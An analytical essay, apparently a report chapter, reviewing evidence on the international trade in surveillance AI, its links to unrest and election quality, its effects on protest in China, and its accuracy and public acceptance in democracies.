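Some kinds of repression are easy to observe. When a government cuts off the internet, everyone affected notices. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), a count by the digital rights organisation Access Now and its partners, found at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most they have ever recorded. Researchers abroad can also check for blocked websites by testing whether a page loads.

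*Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?* (Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler, 2023) compares remote tests for internet censorship with expert ratings. According to CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, the study found that expert ratings are less likely to miss actual censorship. This is some reassurance about the Digital Society Project's scores, at least on censorship.

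There is no remote test of surveillance to check the experts' judgments against. A camera that matches faces looks the same from the street as one that doesn't, and people usually never learn that a model has read their messages. The experts rely on leaks, court cases and journalism, which are more plentiful in democracies, so they may underestimate surveillance in closed states. They may also overestimate it there by assuming the worst when they can see very little, and it is unclear which bias is larger.

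Better data may come from a University of Rhode Island project that Mark describes in *Digital Repression and Governance of Networks and Surveillance (DRAGONS) Dataset*. The project aims to record whether an act of digital repression happened, where, who was responsible and whom they targeted. These records would show how governments use their tools.

Existing data might also help show whether repression depends on a government's tools or its institutions. Besides his repression score, Feldstein calculates a score for the capacity to repress, based on experts' answers about what a government could do if it wanted to, such as filter or shut down the internet. If repression depended on capacity, democracies with high capacity would repress about as much as autocracies with the same capacity, and the difference between them would shrink as capacity spread. The difference would persist if repression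 depended on institutions. The capacity score reflects little about face recognition, so this would test the general idea with older tools.

About half of the world's governments had surveillance AI by 2022, and whether a country was a democracy did little to predict whether its government had it. A democracy's purchase of face recognition is therefore poor evidence that it is becoming more like China. When it bought the system and what was happening in the country at the time may be more informative.

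## Who buys surveillance AI, and when

Feldstein's counts of adoption leave out who sold each system, in what year, and what the buyer was dealing with at the time. Beraja and colleagues, economists at MIT, Harvard and Oxford, recorded all three for surveillance AI sold across borders between 2008 and 2021. They concluded that the trade may be making mature democracies and other countries less alike, though some of their evidence is much stronger than the rest.

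### Finding the deals

The international classification of traded goods has no code for AI, so the economists built their own list of sales. They began with the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 index, where 313 of the 1,300 items described a sale. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company the index named, which produced another 15,351 sources. They did the same for 2,878 surveillance companies from a financial database. Software picked out the seller, the buyer and the year, and a person checked each entry.

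The economists found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. One is Huawei's 2015 "safe city" project in Laos. Others have no obvious connection with repression, such as the security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The economists also counted sales to private firms, because these firms often supply governments.

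Most of the descriptive figures cover the 100 largest economies. Among these, China made 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 deals with 57. The study sorts the 100 into 48 mature democracies and 52 "low-Polity" countries, a group that combines autocracies and weak democracies.

| Average number of import deals, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Low-Polity countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
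| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

On average, mature democracies therefore make more than twice as many deals to import surveillance AI as the others. This agrees with the adoption counts. Wealth is probably part of the reason again, and a few very large importers also pull the average up. Beraja and colleagues asked whether low-Polity countries buy more surveillance AI than would be expected from their other trade.

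### Comparing surveillance AI with other goods

For each exporter, importer and product, they recorded whether any trade took place. The products were surveillance AI and a set of other "frontier" goods from United Nations statistics, which stand in for fields like robotics, space and genomics. They then estimated

trade = b0 + b1·low + b2·AI + b3·(low × AI) + controls + error

Here *trade* is 1 if the exporter sold the product to the importer and 0 otherwise. *Low* is 1 for a low-Polity importer, and *AI* is 1 if the product is surveillance AI. The regression controls for the size of the economies and the distance between them, and some versions also control for shared borders, language, religion or legal system. Since the outcome is 0 or 1, each coefficient is a change in the probability of a sale.

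The coefficient b1 is the gap between low-Polity countries and mature democracies in buying other frontier goods. The gap for surveillance AI is b1 + b3. So b3 measures how much larger the gap is for surveillance AI than for other frontier goods.

Suppose China sells other frontier goods to every country, but sells surveillance AI to 40% of mature democracies and 62% of low-Polity countries. The gap between the two groups is zero for other goods and 22 percentage points for AI, so b3, the difference between those gaps, is 0.22. This is close to what the economists found for China.

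| Exporter | b1 (gap for other goods) | b3 | Standard error of b3 | b1 + b3 (gap for surveillance AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All countries | −0.038 | 0.033 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| China | −0.004 | 0.222 | 0.103 | 0.218 |
| United States | −0.003 | −0.015 | 0.077 | −0.018 |

(The standard error measures how far an estimate could be off by chance. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.)

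The last column shows that autocracies and weak democracies are half a point less likely to import surveillance AI than mature democracies of similar size and distance from the seller. The claim that they are more likely to import it is based on the row for all countries, where b3 is positive because they buy even less of everything else.

This can mislead, because most pairs of countries have no surveillance AI deal. If nobody had sold surveillance AI, the gap for AI would be zero, the gap for other goods would still be −0.038, and b3 would be +0.038, slightly more than the actual estimate. So this result is almost no evidence that such countries especially want surveillance. In the abstract of their 2023 working paper, Beraja and colleagues made the claim only about imports from China, a narrower claim that is much better supported.

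### China's customers

A low-Polity country was about 22 percentage points more likely than a comparable mature democracy to have bought surveillance AI from China, though the plausible range is wide, from about 2 points to 43. American exports leaned toward neither group. The average mature democracy bought three times as many American systems as the average low-Polity country, mostly because of differences in the size of their economies. Surveillance AI was the only frontier technology for which China's sales leaned toward low-Polity countries.

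An older working paper from the University of Oxford, *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, found a similar pattern with a different technology. Chinese and Russian methods of controlling information spread more readily to hybrid and authoritarian regimes, especially those with ties to either country.

One explanation for why Chinese exports lean toward autocracies is that repressive governments want what China makes, since police data may have made Chinese firms especially good at products for political control. Another is that American companies refuse to sell to these governments. Three of the 23 American firms in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced restrictions, starting with Microsoft in 2018. Beraja and colleagues tested this explanation by looking only at deals before 2018. China's lean toward autocracies was 0.166, somewhat smaller than in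 the full data, while American sales leaned toward mature democracies by 0.230. The restrictions can't explain why American exports leaned less toward autocracies than Chinese ones did.

American deals clearly leaned toward mature democracies before 2018, but that lean disappeared once the economists included deals from 2018 to 2021. American firms as a group must have found new customers in countries with low Polity scores during the years when some of them were announcing restraint. The difference between the Chinese and American coefficients fell from about 0.40 to 0.24. The estimates are noisy, but they fit the idea that sellers in the two countries were becoming more alike.

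(One of the checks may contain a mistake. The Chinese estimates for deals before 2018 match those for deals found through Feldstein's bibliography to the third decimal place, in all four versions. Two different samples would hardly ever produce this.)

A simpler explanation for China's lean toward less democratic buyers is price. The regression controls for the total size of the buyer's economy but not for income per head, and countries with low Polity scores are mostly poorer. The economists repeated the analysis with each of 167 other characteristics in place of regime type. Countries with above-median national income per head were 24 points less likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other goods, an association as strong as the one with regime type. The study doesn't include income per head and regime type in the same regression, which would help to show which matters more.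 It does include Chinese aid alongside regime type, and aid makes almost no difference.

Poorer countries are also less likely to have an AI industry. According to a Brookings Institution summary of an early version of Beraja and colleagues' paper, Chinese sales leaned toward autocracies and weak democracies that lacked domestic AI investment or were experiencing unrest.

Price and politics can both influence a purchase, as they did in Nepal. According to the Associated Press investigation *US tech enabled China’s surveillance empire*, which drew on thousands of Nepali procurement documents, Nepal's police first considered buying American radios for the country's two biggest cities. The Chinese company Hytera offered comparable equipment for much less, and China eventually donated the $5.5 million system. But China also wanted it to cover the area near the border with Tibet, a route for Tibetan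 refugees, and Nepal agreed. A list of commercial deals would probably omit this system because it was a gift.

### Buying during unrest

If governments buy surveillance AI to suppress dissent, they should buy more of it when people are protesting. To test this, Beraja and colleagues followed the low-Polity countries from year to year. Their measure of unrest comes from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They estimated, for country *j* in year *t*,

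deal(j, t) = Σ b(h)·unrest(j, t+h) + country(j) + year(t) + error

*Deal* is 1 if the country bought surveillance AI from China that year. The sum covers unrest from two years before that year to two years after, with one year as the baseline. The *country* term removes permanent differences between countries, so each country is compared with itself at other times. The *year* term removes worldwide trends such as falling prices.

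| Buyers and seller | Effect of unrest in the same year | Standard error | With controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-Polity countries, from China | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.094 to 0.097 |
| Mature democracies, from China | −0.055 | 0.049 | −0.074 to −0.071 |
| Low-Polity countries, from the United States | 0.110 | 0.152 | 0.229 to 0.236 |

When unrest in a country with a low Polity score rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical fluctuation, the country became about 7 percentage points more likely to sign a deal with a Chinese company that year. With controls for the country's own trend, total trade and GDP, the increase is about 9.5 points, roughly two standard errors from zero. Purchases did not rise before unrest did, which makes it less likely that unrest and purchases were both following a longer trend.

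Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest. The difference between the first two rows is 0.128, about two standard errors, and it is somewhat clearer with controls. I think the groups probably differ, but this is not established. The direct comparison matters because finding no evidence of an effect in one group and weak evidence in the other would not by itself prove a difference between them.

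Besides protests and violence, the unrest measure counts investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval, which any country has during an ordinary political quarrel. The timing is also a little strange. A city-wide surveillance system can take years to plan, yet purchases rise in the same year as unrest and not in the next. Unrest may lead a government to sign or announce a deal already under negotiation, or governments may respond quickly with small purchases. In Kathmandu, for example, police installed the first cameras around the Boudhanath shrine in 2012 and added 35 with night vision after a Tibetan monk set himself on fire there in 2013. The city's first "safe city" project came in 2016.

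The data do not show that governments facing unrest turn to China in particular. Beraja and colleagues write that they see no such response in imports from the United States, but their estimate for American imports is larger than the one for Chinese imports and far less precise. It is compatible with no effect, or with one several times the size of the Chinese estimate.

They also buy arms from China at such times, the economists found, but Chinese investment in construction and infrastructure does not follow a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that the AI deals are just a by-product of closer economic ties.

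### What happened to elections

The economists then asked whether countries that bought surveillance AI during unrest later had worse elections. They combined 27 yes-or-no questions about each election, such as whether the government harassed the opposition or whether monitors alleged fraud, into one index of electoral quality. They compared the index's average for 2005–2007, before the AI trade began, with its level at the end of the period.

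Among 46 countries with low Polity scores, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw electoral quality fall further. The coefficient is −0.556, with a standard error of 0.209, and it stays between −0.526 and −0.704 with various controls. This is a big association, since the electoral quality index typically varies by about 0.6 between these countries. In 45 mature democracies, the coefficient is slightly positive and ranges from −0.157 to 0.289 with controls, so there is no clear fall.

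Beraja and colleagues say that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move toward greater political control, so their occurring together is not evidence that the cameras damaged the elections. A president determined to stay in office may order cameras, buy arms and harass the opposition in the same year. In that case, the elections would have got worse even without the cameras.

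Two of their own results support this caution. American surveillance AI is associated with a similar decline in low-Polity countries, −0.671, though with a standard error of 0.360. If the seller makes little difference, the buyer's intentions probably explain much of the decline. When the economists count only "smart city" deals, in which the government is explicitly the purchaser, the coefficient shrinks to −0.206 with a standard error of 0.240. They describe this result as similar but smaller, though it cannot be distinguished from zero.

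Another problem is that the index partly measures unrest itself. Some of its questions cover riots after the election and violence around it, and the study focuses on purchases made during unrest, so part of the association may come from how it was measured. The component for peaceful elections falls most steeply, by 0.774, while the component for fair elections, which covers things like banning opposition candidates, shows no clear fall.

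Mature democracies that bought during unrest also did worse on peaceful elections once the economists controlled for total unrest (coefficient −0.482, standard error 0.180). So the two groups differ less clearly than they appear to on the overall index.

Finally, the economists counted how many low-Polity countries became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest, one did (about 5%). Of the 23 that imported less, five did (22%). If imports made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided in the same direction about one time in nine. If one of the five democratizations had happened in the high-import group instead, the figures would have been two in 21 and four in 23. The economists mention the small sample, but it deserves more emphasis. The difference is suggestive but should carry little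 weight.

### Two paths, or one untested one

Beraja and colleagues infer "divergent institutional paths" from these results. A mature democracy that buys a Chinese system keeps its elections, while a weak democracy or autocracy that buys the same system under pressure from protesters becomes more repressive. Over time, the technology would reinforce existing differences between countries. The model of cost and penalty produces this kind of gap when monitoring becomes cheap.

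The evidence for divergence is decent but incomplete, mostly because the test of whether mature democracies respond to unrest covers only imports from China. A rich democracy that wanted to watch its protesters would probably buy from its own companies or from an ally. The United States is the second-largest exporter in the data, but the data exclude purchases by its police from American firms because those sales cross no border. The study therefore shows that mature democracies do not turn to China for surveillance AI during unrest, but they may still buy it elsewhere.

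The low-Polity group includes everything from closed autocracies to countries with real but shaky elections. If buying surveillance AI accompanies democratic decline mainly in the shaky democracies, those countries are converging with the autocracies even as both move away from the mature democracies. If it happens mainly in countries that were already autocracies, the gap between autocracies and all democracies widens. The published results pool the two kinds of country, so the study can't show which is happening.

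A smaller concern is how Beraja and colleagues found the deals. They relied heavily on company announcements, and an American firm might keep quiet about a sale to a dictator. They point out that firms do publicise such sales, including an American one to Kuwait, and that China's advantage over other exporters remains when they drop the United States from the data. But dropping one country doesn't solve the problem of buyers who demand secrecy. The data are also better at showing that a deal happened than how big it was, because only about 5% of deals have contract values. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for China's deals and $21.5 million for the rest.

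### The same suppliers on both sides

China's customers for surveillance AI are split almost equally between mature democracies and countries that score low on the Polity scale of democracy. Huawei has wired more than 200 cities worldwide with sensors, according to the Associated Press. Russian companies also sell to both groups. In Popova's *Russia Exports Digital Surveillance Despite Sanctions*, the founder of the think tank Ethics and Technology complains that these companies' clients include democracies whose leaders say they oppose digital authoritarianism.

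The Chinese industry itself grew partly from American technology. The Associated Press traces several of the main companies:

- Uniview, which makes cameras and developed some that track ethnic groups such as Uyghurs and Tibetans, was the Chinese video-surveillance business of Hewlett-Packard until a deal in 2011. It later supplied Kathmandu's first safe city project.
- Hikvision and Dahua, China's two largest makers of surveillance cameras, worked with Intel and Nvidia to add AI to their products until American sanctions in 2019. Amazon's cloud division still provides services to both, which is legal. Amazon says that it follows American law and does not itself offer surveillance infrastructure.
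- Hytera, which supplied Nepal's police radios, admitted in a plea agreement that it had stolen technology from the American company Motorola.

Another investigation, the Associated Press's *USA* (2025), describes the Yangs, a rural Chinese family living under a surveillance network based on American technology and meant to predict what they will do.

Buyers who share suppliers get similar tools, even when they want them for different purposes. Many of the Chinese cameras in Nepal come with face recognition and tracking software, so a city that buys them to deter thieves can also use them to follow protesters. A template for Nepali government tenders requires cameras to work with Hikvision's cloud service, which makes it harder to switch suppliers later.

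The international market is good evidence that democracies and autocracies are converging on the same surveillance tools, but weak evidence that they use them in the same ways. Sania and colleagues cite this market as evidence that authoritarian practices, including the expansion of surveillance infrastructure, are not confined to authoritarian states. The market does show that the tools are widely available, but buyers decide whom to watch with them. The same market includes a Bosch camera on a bridge and a Uniview camera outside a Tibetan shrine.

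### The market since 2021

The deals in the trade study end in 2021, and later evidence is less complete. The Associated Press puts the number of countries that Chinese companies supply with surveillance technology at 150 or more. Comparing that figure with the 83 in the study cannot measure growth, because the newer figure includes plain cameras and Pakistan's censorship firewalls and is not limited to the 100 largest economies.

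Company accounts do give a consistent series for one seller, Hikvision. Its *2026年7月25日投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), a record of a call with investors, reports overseas revenue of 12.9 billion yuan from the company's main business in the first half of 2026, up 5.8% on a year earlier. That is more than twice the 5.8 billion yuan from its domestic public-sector unit. However, many of the foreign customers are shops, factories and households, and the accounts do not separate out foreign police forces. Hikvision listed pressure from the United States and other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance among its difficulties, and said instability in some regions had affected foreign sales.

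That pressure may be dividing the market. Tibet Policy Institute's *Nepal, Belt and Road to Big Brother* describes a "bifurcated" world in which democracies increasingly exclude Chinese surveillance equipment while authoritarian and developing countries build it into their infrastructure. The institute belongs to the Tibetan exile movement and has reason to describe the divide starkly. The countries it cites as excluding the equipment are the United States and close allies such as Australia and Britain, while many developing countries that still buy from China are democracies.

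Even a complete split in the market would not settle whether democracies and autocracies are becoming alike. The American restrictions concern security and human rights abuses by Chinese companies, and a government that takes down its Hikvision cameras can replace them with American, Japanese or German ones. Chinese companies would then make fewer deals with mature democracies, and the regression would show an even stronger Chinese lean toward autocracies, but the public would be watched as closely as before. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, from October 2026, concludes that technologies are eroding human rights in both democratic and authoritarian settings. This is a campaigning organisation's judgement and not a measurement of the gap, but it is a reason not to assume that governments with different suppliers use surveillance differently.

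Export controls also have limits. Beraja and colleagues want governments to regulate surveillance AI like other goods that can harm people in third countries, such as technology with both civilian and military uses. But Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, used Chinese government and corporate records to map the supply chains behind surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found procurement networks designed to stay ahead of sanctions. Buyers may also have a choice of exporters. Amnesty Journal's *Vernetzte Repression* (2026) counts Russia and Iran, along with China, among the states that export surveillance technology. If unrest creates the demand, as the trade study implies, a ban by one exporter may mostly lead buyers to switch suppliers.

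The products have changed most. In *How to catch a baddie*, Tay (2026) reports seeing a robot dog at a police technology fair in the Chinese city of Lianyungang in September 2026. It fires a net at a person holding a knife and, according to its makers, responds on its own to more than 200 situations. Hikvision says it has launched over a thousand products based on large AI models. The best seller it mentions lets users search video by typing a description, and the company sold more than 100,000 of these devices between March 2025 and July 2026. An officer who doesn't know a person's face or name may now be able to find them in the footage by typing something like "a man in a red coat carrying a banner".

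The next stage of surveillance AI will be harder to track with trade data. Beraja and colleagues could find camera networks because each one needs a contract and a shipment, and usually gets a public opening. A police force that wants a language model to read messages can subscribe to a cloud service, or download a model whose weights are public and run it on its own computers. If it downloads the model, there is no seller, deal or press release to find.

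## What surveillance AI does to protest, crime and public trust

The trade study links purchases of surveillance AI with worse elections, but it cannot show whether the systems had any effect. Research inside China offers better evidence because local governments there bought similar systems at different times. Researchers can therefore compare places that had the systems with places that did not yet have them.

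### Unrest first, then face recognition

Before their trade study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined China's own purchases in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts to a list of 7,837 companies that make face-recognition AI, which left 28,023 contracts with the police and other security bodies. In one 2018 contract, a company agreed to build a system covering at least 30 million people for a city police department in Heilongjiang province.

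They compared these contracts with 9,267 episodes of unrest recorded in the GDELT news database from 2014 to 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as a threatened boycott.

Local police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the tier of government between county and province) rose by one standard deviation, its police signed about 0.2 standard deviations more AI contracts in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers and more of the recruits went to desk jobs, as we would expect if AI makes surveillance cheaper.

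### A test that uses the weather

It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because restless places buy more AI and a simple comparison would make AI look like a cause of unrest. To address this, the economists used the weather, which the police do not control. Rain or thunder can affect whether people in one city join a wave of unrest that has already started elsewhere. An algorithm chose the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Weather alone predicted little, but it mattered on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China.

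For each prefecture and quarter, they then estimated

unrest = b1·AI + b2·weather + b3·(weather × AI) + controls + error

*Weather* is the amount of unrest expected from the weather, and *AI* is the stock of security contracts the prefecture had built up by the previous quarter. The controls include terms for each prefecture and quarter, like the country and year terms in the trade study. The coefficient b2 measures how strongly unrest responds to *weather* where the police have an average amount of AI. The coefficient b3 measures how much that response changes with each extra standard deviation of AI, so it should be negative if AI suppresses unrest.

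| What the prefecture had more of | b2 | b3 | Standard error of b3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police face recognition | 0.918 | −0.227 | 0.115 |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | 0.911 | −0.569 | 0.228 |
| AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.938 | −0.044 | 0.030 |
| Past unrest | 0.977 | −0.011 | 0.019 |

In prefectures with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation larger, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Face recognition combined with cameras cuts the effect of weather by about 60%, while cameras alone make no difference. AI in hospitals and schools has no clear effect, so it is less likely that prefectures with police AI were calmer just because they were better run.

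The estimate for face recognition is imprecise. The true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half.

The result also concerns only how strongly unrest rises when conditions favour it, not the total amount of unrest. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had about as much unrest as those with less (b1 = −0.008). Those with more AI and cameras together had more unrest. This does not mean the tools failed, because troubled places buy more of them.

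Another worry is that a police force that buys AI might also keep protests out of the news, which GDELT relies on. The economists found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are for censors, and their counts resembled those from Radio Free Asia. These checks reduce the worry but don't rule out censorship.

### What the contracts did for the companies

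Selling to police after unrest also helped companies develop new products. Beraja and colleagues followed firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, such a firm released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers.

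Because these firms might simply have had good political connections, the economists compared them with firms whose first contract, in an equally restless prefecture, came from another public body. The firms with security contracts still produced four to ten more software products, depending on the model, though one of the six estimates is too noisy to distinguish from zero. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large effect given how few of them export at all.

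"AI-tocracy" is the paper's name for a possible cycle in which unrest leads the state to buy AI, the AI helps the state control unrest, and the money and police data help companies make better AI. If the cycle is strong, China could stay both autocratic and inventive, without the pressure toward freedom that the 1960s theorists expected industry to create. Beraja and colleagues do not go that far. They do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability, or repression the main reason for its progress in AI. They measure innovation by counting software registrations, and they describe the products as mostly small advances.

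State purchases also stimulate innovation in democracies. The paper mentions DARPA, the American military research agency whose projects led to the internet. Autocracies may differ in that the same purchases also help keep the government in power.

### From welfare to arrests

*To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) presents a theory that predicts surveillance will lead dictators to make more targeted arrests and spend less on the public. A dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance with welfare payments. Once surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, it is cheaper to arrest them.

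Xu tested it with the Golden Shield, a Chinese police network. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Much of this technology predates modern face recognition, so the study is evidence about digital surveillance in general, which AI has since made more powerful.

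Xu compared how spending changed in the roughly 40 prefectures that finished the first phase by 2005 and the roughly 280 that finished later. Counties in the early group increased spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6% more than the others. A second method, which allows for the possibility that places already spending more on repression finished sooner, gives a difference of 3.6%. If each method errs in the direction Xu expects, the true figure lies between the two. Compared with what they would otherwise have spent, the early counties spent about 29 million yuan more on security, about 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly.

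For the second phase, Xu counted known political prisoners from 2006 to 2017. The 660 pilot counties with completed camera systems each detained about 0.095 more activists a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. Detentions therefore nearly doubled, from a very low base. That is about 60 more people a year across the pilot counties. The data include only cases that human rights groups heard about.

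Xu identified the 40 early prefectures by their awards from the Ministry of Public Security, and police forces that win awards may be keener in other ways too, which would make the two groups harder to compare. Security spending in both groups followed similar trends before 2005, which supports the comparison, but the data cover only two years afterwards.

The results for farming are also puzzling. Grain harvests in the pilot counties were about 5% lower than Xu's model predicted, and oil crops were 11% lower. Xu presents this as a sign that the state was neglecting farmers. But street cameras in towns are unlikely to reduce harvests, and the pilot counties may have been turning farmland into suburbs faster than the controls for population, land and industry could capture.

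By 2017 the pilot counties no longer detained more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. The other counties may also have caught up by installing their own cameras.

### Protests that continue anyway

Surveillance does not seem to be stopping protest in China. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026), which collects reports from the news, civil society groups and Chinese social media, counted 5,343 dissent events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. Carrozza and colleagues treat the rise as a reason to doubt that AI gives autocracies decisive control. They argue that surveillance makes protests harder to organise but does not remove the reasons people protest, such as unpaid wages or demolished homes.

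The counts then fell to 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, down 45% from a year earlier, according to Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026). The third quarter had 948, down 33% from a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report 吳 (2026), *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*.

But the Monitor can only count protests it finds evidence of. In February 2026, China's internet regulator ordered platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half from March to June. If protests were as frequent as before but only half as many posts about them stayed online, the Monitor could easily have recorded a fall of around 45%.

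The same problem affects the rise in 2025. Censors had run a similar campaign at the start of 2024, so the 2024 total was probably too low. If they relaxed later, some of the 44% increase came from protests becoming visible again. The Monitor's numbers show that protest remains common in China, but they aren't reliable enough to show precisely how fast it is growing or shrinking.

Detaining protesters does not always end a protest. In June 2026, residents of Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man they accused of killing cats and dogs. The police detained some of them on the first day, but more people came. The protest lasted four days, until the authorities broke it up.

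### Why both findings can be true

The number of protests can rise even while surveillance prevents many of them. In a made-up example, a country has 1,000 disputes one year that would turn into protests if nobody interfered, and the police prevent 10% of those protests, leaving 900. A few years later, an economic slump has doubled the disputes to 2,000, and better technology lets the police prevent 25%, leaving 1,500. Protests have risen by two thirds despite the better technology.

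China's economy has given people more to protest about. Freedom House counted 60% more protests over unpaid wages in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year than in the same period a year earlier. Protests over land seizures and evictions increased about fivefold from 2023 to 2025.

The tools also work better against some protesters than others. Face recognition threatens an organiser who needs to stay anonymous, but it does little to deter a builder who climbs onto a roof to demand back pay, because the builder wants to be noticed. Of the detentions Xu studied, 82% were for offences such as association, speech and spreading information, the activities that turn separate grievances into a movement. A government can tolerate hundreds of small wage disputes as long as they stay separate, but it cannot always prevent protests from joining up. In 2022, protests against zero-covid restrictions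 spread across China and turned against the central leadership.

The two sets of evidence also cover different years. The unrest data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, and the Monitor starts in June 2022. A better test would match the protests the Monitor records to each prefecture's AI purchases.

### Does being watched erode trust?

Carrozza and colleagues also suggest that surveillance may defeat its own purpose. People who know the state is watching them and repeatedly encounter censorship may lose trust in the state, and research links lower trust with more protest. The paper offers this as a possible mechanism but does not measure it.

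Other research on China points the other way. In the abstract of a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reports that surveillance by software and by human agents both deter political participation. But Xu finds that digital surveillance is unintrusive, and infers that it can expand quickly without much resistance. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they start to watch themselves and one another. They expect the effect to fade as people get used to the monitoring and reconsider how risky it is to disobey.

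How much trust a government loses probably depends on what people notice. Few people think about a public camera, but they notice when censors delete an online post about their own street. If so, the Chinese government would lose more trust through censorship than through face recognition. This is a guess, and the claim that surveillance erodes trust is the least tested of those considered here.

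### Crime, arrests and errors in democracies

The Chinese results do not necessarily apply to democracies. Face recognition may deter protest organisers in China because the police can detain people for organising, and it is less of a threat in countries where they cannot. Evaluations in democracies have mostly measured whether the tools reduce crime rather than whether they deter protest.

The evidence on predictive policing software is mixed. In a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) found no significant reduction in property crime, though some districts did not follow the programme consistently. In Chicago, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied a police list of people judged most likely to be involved in gun violence. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a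 shooting. Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported the best result, from trials in Los Angeles and Kent. Patrols that followed the software's forecasts cut crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed human analysts' forecasts had no significant effect. Some of these researchers had founded a company that sold the software.

Fewer good studies have evaluated face recognition. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted the technology, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. A study by Johnson and colleagues (2022), which covered arrests more broadly, linked it with a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates. Both findings could be right if police use face recognition differently for minor offences. Cities also choose when to adopt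 it, often along with other changes in policing, so neither result is as reliable as one from a randomised trial.

The error rate of live facial recognition depends on its settings. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the system that London's police use. At the recommended setting, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it recognised 89% of the people on the list who walked past and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 of everyone else. If 60,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the list, the system will flag about nine of those ten and about ten other people, so roughly half of its alerts will be wrong. A looser setting catches more people on the list but also flags more people who are not, and the laboratory found that Black people then faced more false alerts than others.

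None of these evaluations measured protest, and there appears to be no published study of whether police face recognition reduces protest in a democracy. The closest evidence is about an older kind of surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that people read fewer terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. So surveillance can make people in a democracy more cautious about what they read, but Penney did not test whether it keeps them away from demonstrations.

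A test of convergence would need to compare surveillance AI's effects on protest in democracies and autocracies. That is not yet possible, because there is one careful estimate for China and nothing comparable for any democracy. *How authoritarianism transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, also calls for more comparative studies.

### Who accepts face recognition

If people in democracies came to accept surveillance as readily as people in autocracies appear to, their governments would have less to fear from voters. *Between Security and Convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) surveyed 6,633 internet users in four countries about face recognition. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with the United Kingdom and the United States in between. The large difference between Germany and the other two democracies suggests that regime type is not the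 only influence on acceptance.

The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because people may not tell a survey what they think. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) tested for this with list experiments, which hide individual answers. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements and ask only how many of them each person agrees with. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one.

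When asked directly, over 90% of Chinese respondents say they support the government, but in list experiments, support for the Communist Party was between 50% and 70%. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40% of people from joining protests against the regime. They did not ask about face recognition, which is a less dangerous subject than the Party. But if Chinese respondents overstate their acceptance of it by even half as much as they overstate their support for the Party, China's lead over Britain and the United States would shrink considerably.

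Even honest answers about surveillance depend on what people know about it. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) ran an experiment with 750 Chinese students on the social credit system, a set of schemes that reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. Students who learned that the state could use it for repression supported it less. Telling students that it helped keep order did not raise their support, perhaps because they had already heard that from the government.

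## Data laws: similar texts, different limits on the state

Angry voters, courts and regulators can all deter a government from watching people. The power of courts and regulators depends on data governance, the rules on who may collect, keep, move and read personal data, including the state's exemptions. Most countries now have similarly worded rules for companies. The limits on the state differ far more, mainly in who decides whether an agency has gone too far.

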